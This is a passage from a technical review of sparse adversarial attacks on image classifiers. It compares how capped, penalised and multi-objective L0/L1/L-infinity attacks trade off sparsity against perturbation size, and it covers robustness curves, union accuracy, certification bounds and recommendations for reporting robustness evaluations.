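| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Auto-PGD | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SLIDE | 32 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Auto-PGD | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN | 8 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Auto-PGD | 4 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

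The 97% figure partly reflects the selection rule, which required every cap to keep at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. They ranged from 2 to 32 steps, so a cap that suits one attack and model may not suit another.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the comparison. On ViT-B/16, Auto-PGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32 steps. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. The selected cap of 4 steps reached 106% of the uncapped rate, but only 85% of the best rate at any cap. On ResNet-50, where the cap also helped, running Auto-PGD five times instead of once cut the capped version's advantage from 4 percentage points to 2. SLIDE's results need particular care because its capped and uncapped versions bring perturbations back within the limits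 in different ways.

A lower peak could also mean that the capped attacks used less of their L1 limit. To check, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each successful image, using the capped example's actual L1 as the new limit. With Auto-PGD on ResNet-50, the uncapped examples had a median peak of 0.457 and an effective 215 changed values, compared with 0.016 and 1,770 for the capped ones. The cap had therefore spread the same total change over more values.

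On ResNet-50, the capped examples were also closer to the originals under two learned measures of image similarity, LPIPS and DISTS. For Auto-PGD with a cap of 4 steps, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. The authors did not test whether people noticed the changes less.

### Adversarially trained models

The results varied more on adversarially trained models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 attacks, Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32 steps. On a model trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, Auto-PGD and SLIDE needed a cap of 64 steps, and that cap barely lowered the peak.

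Two XCiT transformers, trained to resist L-infinity attacks, gave the most mixed results. On both, even a cap of 64 steps reduced Auto-PGD's success by more than 5%, probably because the models had learned to withstand small changes everywhere, so the attack depended on a few large ones. But SLIDE still worked with a cap of 64 steps on the CIFAR-10 version and 4 steps on the ImageNet version. The tightest workable cap therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

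These comparisons are also based on fewer successful attacks. Auto-PGD fooled the L1-trained model on only 8.7% of 8,706 images, so losing about 38 successes was enough to miss the 95% mark.

### Clipping after the attack

Running an ordinary L1 attack and trimming its largest changes afterwards works badly. Shirian and colleagues compared trimming with applying the cap during the search, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images and a cap of 16 steps.

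| Attack | Success when trimmed afterwards | Success when capped during the search | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 46.7% | 92.2% | 45 |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% | 88 |

FMN probably lost more because its examples are only just misclassified, so almost any trimming restores the correct label. The same problem affects an evaluator who applies a cap only when choosing among finished candidates. If none of them meets the cap, it may be because the attacks did not search for such examples.

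The study reports the peak, the effective number of changed values, and the shares of the total change in the largest 1% and 5% of values separately. It does not combine them into a single concentration score because they describe different properties and need not change by the same amount. In the ResNet-50 comparison with matched L1, the peak fell by 97% and the effective number of changed values rose eightfold. The share in the largest 1% of values fell only from 97% to 85%, and the share in the largest 5% stayed at almost exactly 100%. An average would have depended heavily on which of these measures it included.

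### The case for penalties

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue against preset limits. Their attack, ATOS, penalises both the number of changes and the peak, so the attacker does not have to choose a pixel count or a visibility threshold for each image:

minimise loss + λₛ × smoothed L0 + λ∞ × smoothed L-infinity

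The loss here is for the target label. For single input values, the smoothed L0 is like the one in σ-zero, except that each change δᵢ adds 1 − exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²). ATOS can also treat the three colour values of a pixel, or a block of neighbouring pixels, as one unit.

The smoothed L-infinity avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner encountered. ATOS pushes down every change, not just the largest, in proportion to exp(p(|δᵢ| − peak)). With p = 100, two changes of 0.30 and 0.29 receive 73% and 27% of the push.

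A penalty can adapt to each image, allowing a larger perturbation when the model is hard to fool. A cap would make the attack fail on such an image. That is the right result if the threat model rules out larger changes, but not if the evaluator only wants the closest adversarial example. With ATOS, the attacker still has to choose λₛ and λ∞. The ATOS objective is close to the weighted score of L0 and L-infinity, so it is a natural way to find compromises such as candidate B. Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS succeeded on every image in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests.

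### Ranking success before size

A priority order uses a less important goal only to decide between candidates that are equal on a more important one. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), use one to compare candidates during an evolutionary search:

1. An adversarial example beats a candidate that has not fooled the model.
2. Between two adversarial examples, the one with the lower L2 wins.
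3. Between two candidates that have not fooled the model, the one with the lower loss wins.

The search therefore tries to fool the model first and shrinks the perturbation afterwards. GeCo's scoring has a similar effect. The advantage is that nobody has to decide how to weigh success against distance, because a smaller perturbation can never make up for a failed attack.

Williams and Li compared this rule with ordinary Pareto ranking, which treats low loss and low L2 as equally important. They tested both on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 queries per attack. When any wrong label counted as success, the priority rule succeeded on 85.4% of images and Pareto ranking on 84.3%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the rates were 83.3% and 8.4%. The gap may arise because the search keeps only two candidates at a time, and under Pareto ranking, a candidate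 that changes the image very little can survive however far it is from fooling the model.

The attack also avoids the conflict between sparsity and magnitude, but only by restricting each colour value to a change of −1, 0 or 1. If k values change, L0 is k, L1 is k, L2 is √k and the peak is 1, so lowering L2 always lowers L0. In the 100-value example, this restriction would exclude B, C and D, whose changes are all 0.30 or less. The method therefore can't be used to choose between one large change and ten moderate ones.

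Even here, L0 and L2 agree exactly only if L0 counts input values rather than pixels. Changing all three colours in two pixels gives an L2 of √6, while changing one colour in each of three pixels gives √3, so the second perturbation has a lower L2 but changes more pixels. Valid values also range only from 0 to 1, so a change of +1 to a value of 0.7 adds only 0.3. In one ImageNet test, the priority rule and Pareto ranking changed almost the same number of pixels, 134.0 and 135.7, but their average L2 figures were 45.3 and 67.6. These figures may be squared distances, since fully changing all three colours of 134 pixels gives an ordinary L2 of only about 20.

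### Searching for a range of trade-offs

An evolutionary search like GeCo's genetic algorithm can also keep many trade-offs between perturbation size and sparsity by retaining the Pareto-optimal members of its population. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients, and the attacker does not have to choose a weight before seeing the results.

An early version, *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020), includes a zero perturbation in the starting population. No other candidate can be closer to the original, so the zero perturbation stays at one end of the Pareto front throughout the search. The front runs from the unchanged image to strong attacks, and many of its members may not fool the model.

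Wang and colleagues drop L0 from their three measures before the search begins, reasoning that a candidate with a low L2 often has an acceptable L0 too. The resulting front shows the trade-off between confidence in the true label and L2, but not the one between the number of changes and their size. Candidate C has the lowest L2 but the most changes, a drawback that such a search could miss. The attack instead limits the number of changes by allowing them only in the part of the image that a separate model identifies as important.

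The search left none of the 2,000 photographs correctly classified, with 10,000 queries for each. Wang and colleagues used no weight during the search, but they still needed a rule for picking one example per photograph. They chose the successful example with the lowest L1.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which looks for a single perturbation that works on many images, formulates the problem in two ways. One version searches for a Pareto front of attack strength and visibility. The other maximises attack strength alone, with a lower and an upper limit on the change to each pixel. An evaluator can also trace a front by running a capped attack at several different limits, as SAIF's grid of results roughly does.

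*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) calls the full set of Pareto-optimal perturbations the "adversarial frontier". It argues that accuracy at one perturbation level is not enough to compare models, and proposes a single number, the adversarial hypervolume, to summarise robustness across levels.

### Comparing attacks along a curve

A curve can also correct a misleading comparison between attacks. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transfer attacks in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. At the usual peak limit of 16 steps, basic PGD produces cleaner images than stronger attacks do but succeeds only 32% of the time. When Dai and colleagues varied the limit from 2 to 32 steps, the stronger attacks reached the same 32% at much lower limits and with better image quality than PGD, which suggests that PGD had looked less visible mainly because it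 was weaker.

Their own method, ST, adds a penalty of λ × L-infinity to an existing attack while keeping the peak limit. It stores a correction, v, with one number for each input value, and repeats two steps:

1. Move the perturbation in the attack's usual direction minus v, then bring it back within the peak limit.
2. Add a multiple of the perturbation to v, then use a soft threshold to keep the L1 of v at or below λ.

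The threshold sets the small entries of v to zero, so the correction builds up on the largest changes and shrinks them. This is a primal-dual method because it updates the perturbation and the penalty's correction together.

With MI-FGSM, an iterative fast gradient sign method with momentum, ST raised the average success rate from 42.9% to 44.2% and lowered the LPIPS distance by 31%. Across seven attacks, LPIPS fell by 17% on average, and success rose for six and fell slightly for one. The success rates include results on the model used to make the examples. The evidence on visibility comes from image-quality measures rather than human viewers.

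ST still needs a weight, λ, which Dai and colleagues chose separately for each attack. The penalty also doesn't usually lower the largest change, which in most of their results was at the limit of 16 steps with or without ST. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer values reach the limit with ST. This improvement would change a score based on L2 but not one based on L-infinity. With MI-FGSM, for example, the average signal-to-noise ratio rose by 2.56 decibels, which corresponds to an L2 about a quarter lower.

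### Adjusting the weight to reach a target

An evaluator may know how many pixels an attack should change but not which weight will produce that number. This is a particular problem for attacks that train a separate neural network, called a generator, to produce sparse perturbations by minimising an attack loss plus λ times a sparsity loss. Song and Jung (2026) point out in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that nobody knows in advance how λ will affect density, the share of pixels changed. The relationship differs between attacks and shifts as the generator learns. With a fixed λ, one generator, GPG, stayed at a density of 15% to 18% for much of its training, although the target was 10%.

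Their method measures the average density after each pass through the training data, called an epoch, and adjusts λ:

error = (density − target)/target

new v = (1 − c) × v + κ × error

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + new v

Here v carries part of the last adjustment forward, c controls how quickly that effect fades, and κ sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose λ is 0.020, κ is 0.01, the target is 10% and v starts at 0. A density of 15% gives an error of 0.5, so λ rises to 0.025. If the next density is 8%, the error is −0.2. With c = 1, λ falls to 0.023. With c = 0.5, half of the earlier increase carries over, so λ rises to 0.0255 even though the density is already below the target. This explains why lower values of c made the density overshoot in Song and Jung's tests. With c = 0.5, GPG's density dropped to between 4% and 5% before ending at 10.8%. With c = 0.25, it ended at 12.6%.

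With c = 0.5, all three generators that Song and Jung tested finished within one percentage point of the target. Attacks from two of them also transferred better, even though they changed fewer pixels than before. Their average success against five other convolutional networks rose from 33.0% to 42.1% for GPG and from 25.2% to 40.8% for TSAA, an older generator. The third, EGS-TSSA, barely improved, from 29.2% to 29.5%. It can change only regions that are important to the original model's output, and adjusting λ cannot remove that restriction.

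The method controls only the average density across images. A 10% cap on every image is much stricter, and more than 60% of the perturbations from the original GPG and TSAA exceeded it. When Song and Jung counted only examples within that cap, the method raised average success across ten models from 8.0% to 13.7% for GPG and from 6.4% to 15.7% for TSAA. The unprojected version of sparse-PGD, which applies the cap directly to each image, reached 13.6%. Song and Jung tested only one target density, one original model and one dataset, and they had to lower TSAA's starting λ because the default drove its density to zero.

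### Choosing a method

The last column of the table applies each method to the four candidates from the 100-value example.

| Method | When to use it | What to decide | Main risk | Selected example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | The evaluator can say how far the peak must fall to justify one more change | The weight and the divisors | No weight selects some good compromises | B, at w = 0.5 |
| Cap | The threat model, a viewing test or a detector sets a firm limit | The limit, and which measure to minimise within it | A tight cap may leave no examples, and a loose one may have no effect | D, with the peak capped at 0.25 and L0 minimised |
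| Priority order | One goal matters so much that no gain on another could make up for a loss | The order of the goals | Lower goals only break ties | A, with L0 ranked before the peak |
| Full frontier | Readers may value the measures differently, or the evaluator will choose later | The measures and the computing budget | The search costs more, and picking one example still takes a rule | All four |

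## Reporting robustness with one measure, several measures or a score

An attack gives one distance for each test input, and an evaluator has to summarize hundreds or thousands of them so that readers can compare results. If an attack on five images gives distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and infinity, the median is 0.2. Zero means that the model already misclassified the image, and infinity means that the attack failed.

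Robust accuracy, the share of inputs with a distance above the limit, is 80% at a limit of zero, 60% at 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.4. Plotting it against the limit gives a robustness curve, which starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and passes through 50% at the median distance. The median and the robust accuracy at a fixed limit therefore each give one point on the curve.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) recommends comparing models by their whole robustness curves because results at a single perturbation limit miss properties that affect the comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed these curves and examined when they depend on the measure of perturbation size. It also showed that linear models are too simple to illustrate every effect.

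The linear model used earlier, with multipliers of 3, 2, 2 and 2, suggests why. If the valid range does not restrict the perturbation, the distance to an error is the gap to the threshold divided by a constant, which is 3 for L1, about 4.6 for L2 and 9 for L-infinity. The three curves then have the same shape and differ only in scale. A neural network's decision boundary bends, so an input that is hard to attack under one measure can be easy under another.

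### A ranking that flips between 0.3 and 0.35

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a single limit can mislead. It compares the Madry Lab's adversarially trained model with the paper's own design, ABS, which trains a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. A second version, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white.

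They ran many attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The first three columns of results give median distances.

| Model | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity | Robust accuracy at L-infinity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 11 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Madry model | 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 88% |
| Binary ABS | 36 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 77% |
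| ABS | 22 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 8% |

At a limit of 0.3, the Madry model leads Binary ABS by 11 percentage points, but this lead is gone by 0.35. The Madry model's median is 0.34, so its robust accuracy at 0.35 is at most about 50%. Binary ABS has a median of 0.44, so it still classifies at least half of the images correctly at 0.35. Schott and colleagues' curves also show Binary ABS doing much better at that limit.

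The Madry model's training limit of 0.3 explains the sudden drop just beyond it. Binary ABS benefits because most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so a change of less than 0.5 usually disappears when the model converts the image to black and white. The same conversion gave an ordinary network a median of 0.34, the same as the Madry model's, but it hardly improved the ordinary network's L0 result and slightly worsened its L2 result.

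These distances are upper bounds, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may have an unfair advantage because its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients directly. The flip in rankings is still a useful warning, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in L2 rankings of newer CIFAR-10 models.

The way an evaluator combines attacks also affects the curve. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and took the lowest accuracy any of them reached at each limit. No attack was best at every limit. Each point on their combined curve comes from one attack applied to all inputs, but choosing the best attack for each input can lower the curve further. In Schott and colleagues' test of the ordinary network at an L2 limit of 1.5, the best single attack left 13% of images correctly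 classified, while all the attacks together left 8%.

A fixed accuracy target can also mislead. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their attacks by the distance needed to bring MNIST accuracy below 1%. DeepFool's curve fell almost vertically but stopped just short of that target, so its distance counted as infinite and it ranked 136th out of 192 L2 attacks.

### Robustness under one measure rarely carries over

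The Madry model also shows that robustness can be specific to one type of perturbation. Training against small changes to every pixel raised its median L-infinity distance to 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary network, but its median L0 distance was 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. When the attacks could change up to 12 pixels, they fooled the Madry model on every image, while the ordinary network still classified 19% correctly.

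Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They used Sparse-AutoAttack to test models trained with different kinds of adversarial training. The attack could change up to 20 pixels, with no limit on the size of each change.

| Measure and limit used in training | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0% |
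| L-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| L1, 12 | 2 | 76.2% to 80.7% | 16.8% to 16.9% |
| L0, using an older attack (PGD0) | 2 | 77.5% to 90.0% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
| L0, using sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5% to 89.8% | 36.2% to 61.7% |

Among the models with no L0 training, those trained under L1 did best, which fits L1's use as a substitute for L0. Their protection was still limited. Twenty pixels contain 60 colour values, so a 20-pixel perturbation can have an L1 of up to 60, five times the training limit of 12.

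Training under the right measure is not enough either. The two models trained with PGD0 kept 56.0% and 61.1% of images safe from PGD0, but less than 5% from the ensemble, so they had learned to resist one weak attack rather than sparse changes in general.

### L0-trained models may be weaker than they look

The best results in the table may also be too high. Zhong and Liu tested the same models against attacks that can place two 3-by-3 patches anywhere in the image. These patches change at most 18 pixels, so they also meet the 20-pixel limit. The best L0-trained model classified 61.7% of images correctly under the scattered-pixel attacks, but only 46.7% under the patch attacks. If both tests used the same images, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels cannot be higher than 46.7%.

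The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An L0-trained model resisted scattered attacks of up to 200 pixels on 61.2% of images. It resisted attacks using two 10-by-10 patches, which also change at most 200 pixels, on only 10.0%.

Zhong and Liu attribute the weaker results on patches to a general limitation of adversarial training, which protects less against kinds of perturbation absent from training. However, these patches are within the original limits, so the scattered-pixel attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. One likely reason is that two patches have far fewer possible positions than 200 separate pixels, which makes the search easier.

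Later work reduced the estimate for CIFAR-10 only slightly. Gradient-guided random search, the 2026 attack described earlier, left a model with the same type of training at 58.0%. Tests of L0 robustness should therefore include patch attacks that meet the same pixel limit, even if the threat model does not specify patches.

### The Auto-ART test of ten models

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) seems to measure directly how much robustness models lose when they are tested under other measures. It tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity section of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Robust accuracy averaged over the three measures was 12.3 points lower than under L-infinity alone, and accuracy under each model's worst measure was 23.5 points lower. The four models with published profiles were least robust under L1.

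The direction of the result agrees with the other studies, but the design makes the size of the drop hard to interpret:

- The limits behind the averages are unclear. Talluri lists several for each measure, from 0.01 to 0.3 for L-infinity and from 1 to 10 for L1, without specifying which ones produced the drop. Raising the limit for any measure can make it the weakest.
- The L1 test used only EAD, which performed poorly on some robust models in *AttackBench*. A stronger attack could widen the gap. There was no L0 test.
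- All ten models came from an L-infinity leaderboard, so the test does not show what happens to models trained under other measures.
- The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results, it is the gap between L-infinity and the worst case, and the gap between the average and the worst case is 11.2 points.

The test is therefore a reason to check an L-infinity model under other measures, but 23.5 points is not a reliable estimate of how much robustness such a model will lose.

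### Counting an input as safe only if every attack fails

Union accuracy combines several measures without averaging them. The evaluator sets a limit for each measure and counts an input as safe only if the model classifies it correctly and no attack succeeds within any of the limits.

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that stay safe under every measure. Calculating it exactly requires the results for each input, not just the separate accuracies. Suppose a model keeps 80% of inputs safe under each of three measures. Union accuracy is 80% if the same 20% fail every time, but 40% if no input fails under more than one measure. It can never be higher than the lowest separate accuracy.

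Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, report union accuracy for several training methods on CIFAR-10. Their method, S2O, adds a penalty intended to reduce correlations between a network's weights. They combined it with a 2024 method by Jiang. The table gives percentages, and the averages are calculated from the three separate accuracies. The L1 limit is 12 throughout.

| Limits | Training method | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
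|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 2/255, L2 0.5 | Tramèr, 2019 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| | Croce, 2022 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 55.4 |
| | Jiang, 2024 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 59.1 |
| | Jiang with S2O | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| L-infinity 8/255, L2 1.5 | Tramèr, 2019 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| | Croce, 2022 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 25.5 |
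| | Jiang, 2024 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 43.9 | 37.1 |
| | Jiang with S2O | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 37.5 |

At the smaller limits, Croce's method has a slightly higher average than Tramèr's but a lower union accuracy, so their ranking depends on which summary is used. At the larger limits, their averages differ by about 3 points and their union accuracies by 10. S2O improved Jiang's union accuracy by only 0.8 and 0.4 points.

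In every row, the union accuracy is within 0.1 points of the lowest separate accuracy. L1 determines the result at the smaller limits and L2 at the larger ones, so changing the limits changes which kind of attack the union accuracy mainly reflects.

One of the smaller limits, the L-infinity limit of 2/255, has no effect. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 input values by 2/255 has an L2 of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, so every perturbation within the L-infinity limit is also within the L2 limit of 0.5. The union of the three measures is therefore the same as the union of L1 and L2. An evaluator can check for this with the bounds in the first section before running any attacks.

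*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also reports union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity, for a model that sends each input to specialised sub-networks. The model reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the next-best method, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 37.52%. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 images was 73.58%, so it misclassified nearly half of the images it normally got right when they were attacked under at least one of the three measures.

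Neither set of union accuracies includes L0. Models trained at an L1 limit of 12 resisted 20-pixel attacks on only about 17% of images, so a good union accuracy over the other three measures is weak evidence of robustness to sparse changes.

### Using the weighted score as a limit

A limit on the weighted score can also define a threat model. The attacker may make any change with a score of at most s. For a perturbation that changes k of n values and has a peak of P, this means:

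w × k/n + (1 − w) × P/R ≤ s

Solving for the peak gives:

P/R ≤ (s − wk/n)/(1 − w)

If the right-hand side is greater than 1, only the valid range limits the peak. If it is zero or negative, the attacker cannot change k values.

For n = 100, R = 1, w = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the highest allowed peak is 0.40 − 0.01k. The table also shows the largest L1 and L2 that the limit allows for each number of changes.

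| Values changed (k) | Highest peak | Largest L1 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| 39 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 40 or more | none | – | – |

Candidate B, with ten changes of 0.30, is exactly at the limit. Candidates A, C and D are all outside it.

The score's main advantage over two independent caps is that it limits the number of changes and their size together. Separate caps of 39 changes and a peak of 0.39 would let the attacker use both in full, giving an L1 of 15.2. With the score, each additional changed value lowers the allowed peak by 0.01, at the exchange rate derived earlier, so the L1 never exceeds 4.

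A limit on the weighted score is a poor choice if the attacker can make either one drastic change or many faint ones, but nothing in between. The limit s must be at least 0.505 to allow one value to change over its full range. That limit allows all 100 values to change by 0.01, as intended, but it also allows 50 values to change by 0.51. Union accuracy, with separate limits for sparse and faint changes, is a better measure for this attacker.

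The number of values an attacker can change at a given s also depends on the input size. With the same w and s, an attacker could change 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.30 each. Before comparing results, an evaluator should work out how many values the limit on s lets an attacker change in each dataset, and by how much.

### Measuring robust accuracy under a score limit

The calculation works as it does for any other distance: robust accuracy at s is the share of inputs whose lowest score exceeds s.

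However, the attacks have to search the whole region that the score limit allows. Each k has its own highest allowed peak, so this region is the union of the regions allowed by many pairs of caps. In the example, the evaluator could run attacks capped at 1 change and a peak of 0.39, 10 changes and a peak of 0.30, 20 changes and a peak of 0.20, and 30 changes and a peak of 0.10. An input counts as safe only if every attack fails. Testing only a few pairs can miss successful attacks between them, so the result is an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

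These joint tests matter most for adversarially trained models, which varied much more than standard models in how tight a cap an L1 attack could tolerate in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

Zhong and Liu's results include a small example of such a grid. They attacked an undefended ImageNet-100 model by changing pixels inside a shape and limiting the peak change. The attack chose where to place the shape. The table gives the robust accuracy.

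| Shape | Pixels changed | Peak 8/255 | Peak 16/255 | Peak 32/255 | Peak 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 208 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Letter "A" | 1,747 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The letter at a peak of 8 steps was more effective than the circle at 64. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixels as the unit and w = 0.5, their scores are about 0.033 for the letter and about 0.128 for the circle. The grid shows that the model fails at a very low score and that a small shape needs a much higher peak to have the same effect, whereas a curve based on the score would show only the first.

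### What an average score hides

Suppose one model has a lowest score of 0.25 for every input, while another has 0.05 for half of its inputs and 0.45 for the rest. Both average 0.25. At a limit of 0.2, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 50%.

Two models with identical curves can still have different weaknesses. Suppose both take inputs of 100 values. The first fails on every input after one value changes by 0.39, and the second fails on every input after 30 values change by 0.10 each. At w = 0.5, both kinds of perturbation score 0.20. The next table shows their scores at other weights.

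| Weakness | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change of 0.39 | 0.314 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| 30 changes of 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.260 |

The first model looks more than twice as robust at w = 0.2, and the second looks three times as robust at w = 0.8. Someone who sees only the result at w = 0.5 would think the models are equally robust. The evaluator should therefore publish L0 and the peak with the score. A full comparison at another weight requires a new search, because a different example may have the lowest score.

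Scores that combine robustness with other qualities lose even more information. Talluri's program calculates a security score from accuracy on unaltered inputs (40%), the share of attacks that fail (40%) and the certified share of inputs (20%). If neither has any certified inputs, a model with 95% accuracy that resists 40% of attacks and a model with 80% accuracy that resists 55% both score 0.54. For someone choosing a model for a hostile setting, the 15-point difference in robustness may matter more than anything else in the report.

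### The difference between an attack and a certificate

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal distance, whereas a certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a stated limit. If an attack finds an adversarial example that changes five pixels and a certificate proves that none changes fewer than three, the true minimum is three, four or five.

For a whole test set, true robust accuracy is at least the certified share of inputs and at most the share that survives every attack tried. These bounds can be far apart. For ABS, Schott and colleagues calculated a mean lower bound of 0.69 on the L2 distance, while the median distance their attacks found was 2.3. The lower bound assumes that a numerical search inside the model found the best possible value.

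L0 certificates are difficult because the allowed perturbations do not form a convex set. For example, an attacker who may change only one value can change the first or the second, but the point halfway between those two perturbations changes both, which breaks the limit. Verifiers work most easily with convex sets, so they need a small convex set that contains every allowed perturbation, and the smallest is the convex hull.

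*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes this hull exactly. It divides each change by the room available in that direction. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is half of the 0.8 available above, and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is half of the 0.2 available below. A point is in the hull for t changes if every value is valid and the scaled changes add up to at most t. For a colour pixel, only the largest of its three scaled changes counts.

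The earlier linear model shows why an exact hull helps. Suppose its four values start at 0, can rise to 1, and have multipliers of 3, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker may change two of them. A verifier can calculate the largest possible increase in the model's total in three ways:

- Allow every value to change over its full range: 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9.
- Limit the sum of the scaled changes to 2, but ignore the valid range: 2 × 3 = 6.
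- Apply both restrictions, as the hull does: 3 + 2 = 5.

The true maximum is 5, so the input is safe if the label changes only when the total rises by 5.5. Only the hull gives a bound low enough to prove this.

For a neural network, the verifier also has to replace the non-linear steps with linear bounds. Each replacement adds slack, so the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured this on the first 100 test images of each dataset, allowing any one pixel to change. An exact verifier counted the images that were actually safe.

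| Network | Classified correctly | Truly safe | Proved safe by the new bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the bounds alone would give a certified accuracy of zero, although 61 images were safe, so a failed proof does not show that a model is vulnerable.

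CoVerD, an exact verifier for L0 limits, chooses groups of pixels so that every set of t pixels falls inside at least one group. It tries to prove each group safe and splits any group for which the proof fails. Checking every set separately would be impractical, since an MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. The new bounds let CoVerD prove larger groups safe at once, which made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The timeout was still five hours per image on eight graphics processors.

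The same bounds could in principle certify a limit on the weighted score, because they work with any range of allowed values. For the limit of 0.2 above, four certificates would cover every case: up to 10 changes with a peak of 0.39, up to 20 with 0.29, up to 30 with 0.19 and up to 39 with 0.09. Each covers slightly more than the score limit allows, so failing to obtain one would not prove that the limit is unsafe. Proofs for this many changes would be far harder than the one-pixel proofs in the table.

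### What to publish

1. The threat model, including the reason for each limit, whether L0 counts pixels or input values, and any features that the attacker cannot change. For a weighted score, add n, R, w, s and a short table of the allowed numbers of changes and peaks.
2. The number of test inputs and the model's accuracy on them before any attack.
3. A robustness curve for each measure, with the median and the chosen limit marked. State how the curve counts failed attacks and inputs that the model already misclassifies.
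4. Robust accuracy under each measure and under their union, with all the limits next to the figures. Check whether one limit already contains another.
5. If the result uses a score, its curve, the L0 and peak of the selected examples, and the results of new searches at the lowest and highest plausible weights.
6. The attacks, software versions, settings and number of model runs, including any patch attacks used to test an L0 limit.
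7. A file with one row per input, listing every successful example kept, with its attack, L0, L1, L2, peak and score. Readers can use it to recalculate the union or try another weight on the same examples.
8. Certified results in a separate column, with the verifier, the exact set of changes it covered and the time limit. For example, if attacks break 30 of 100 inputs and a verifier proves 45 safe, report the other 25 as undecided.
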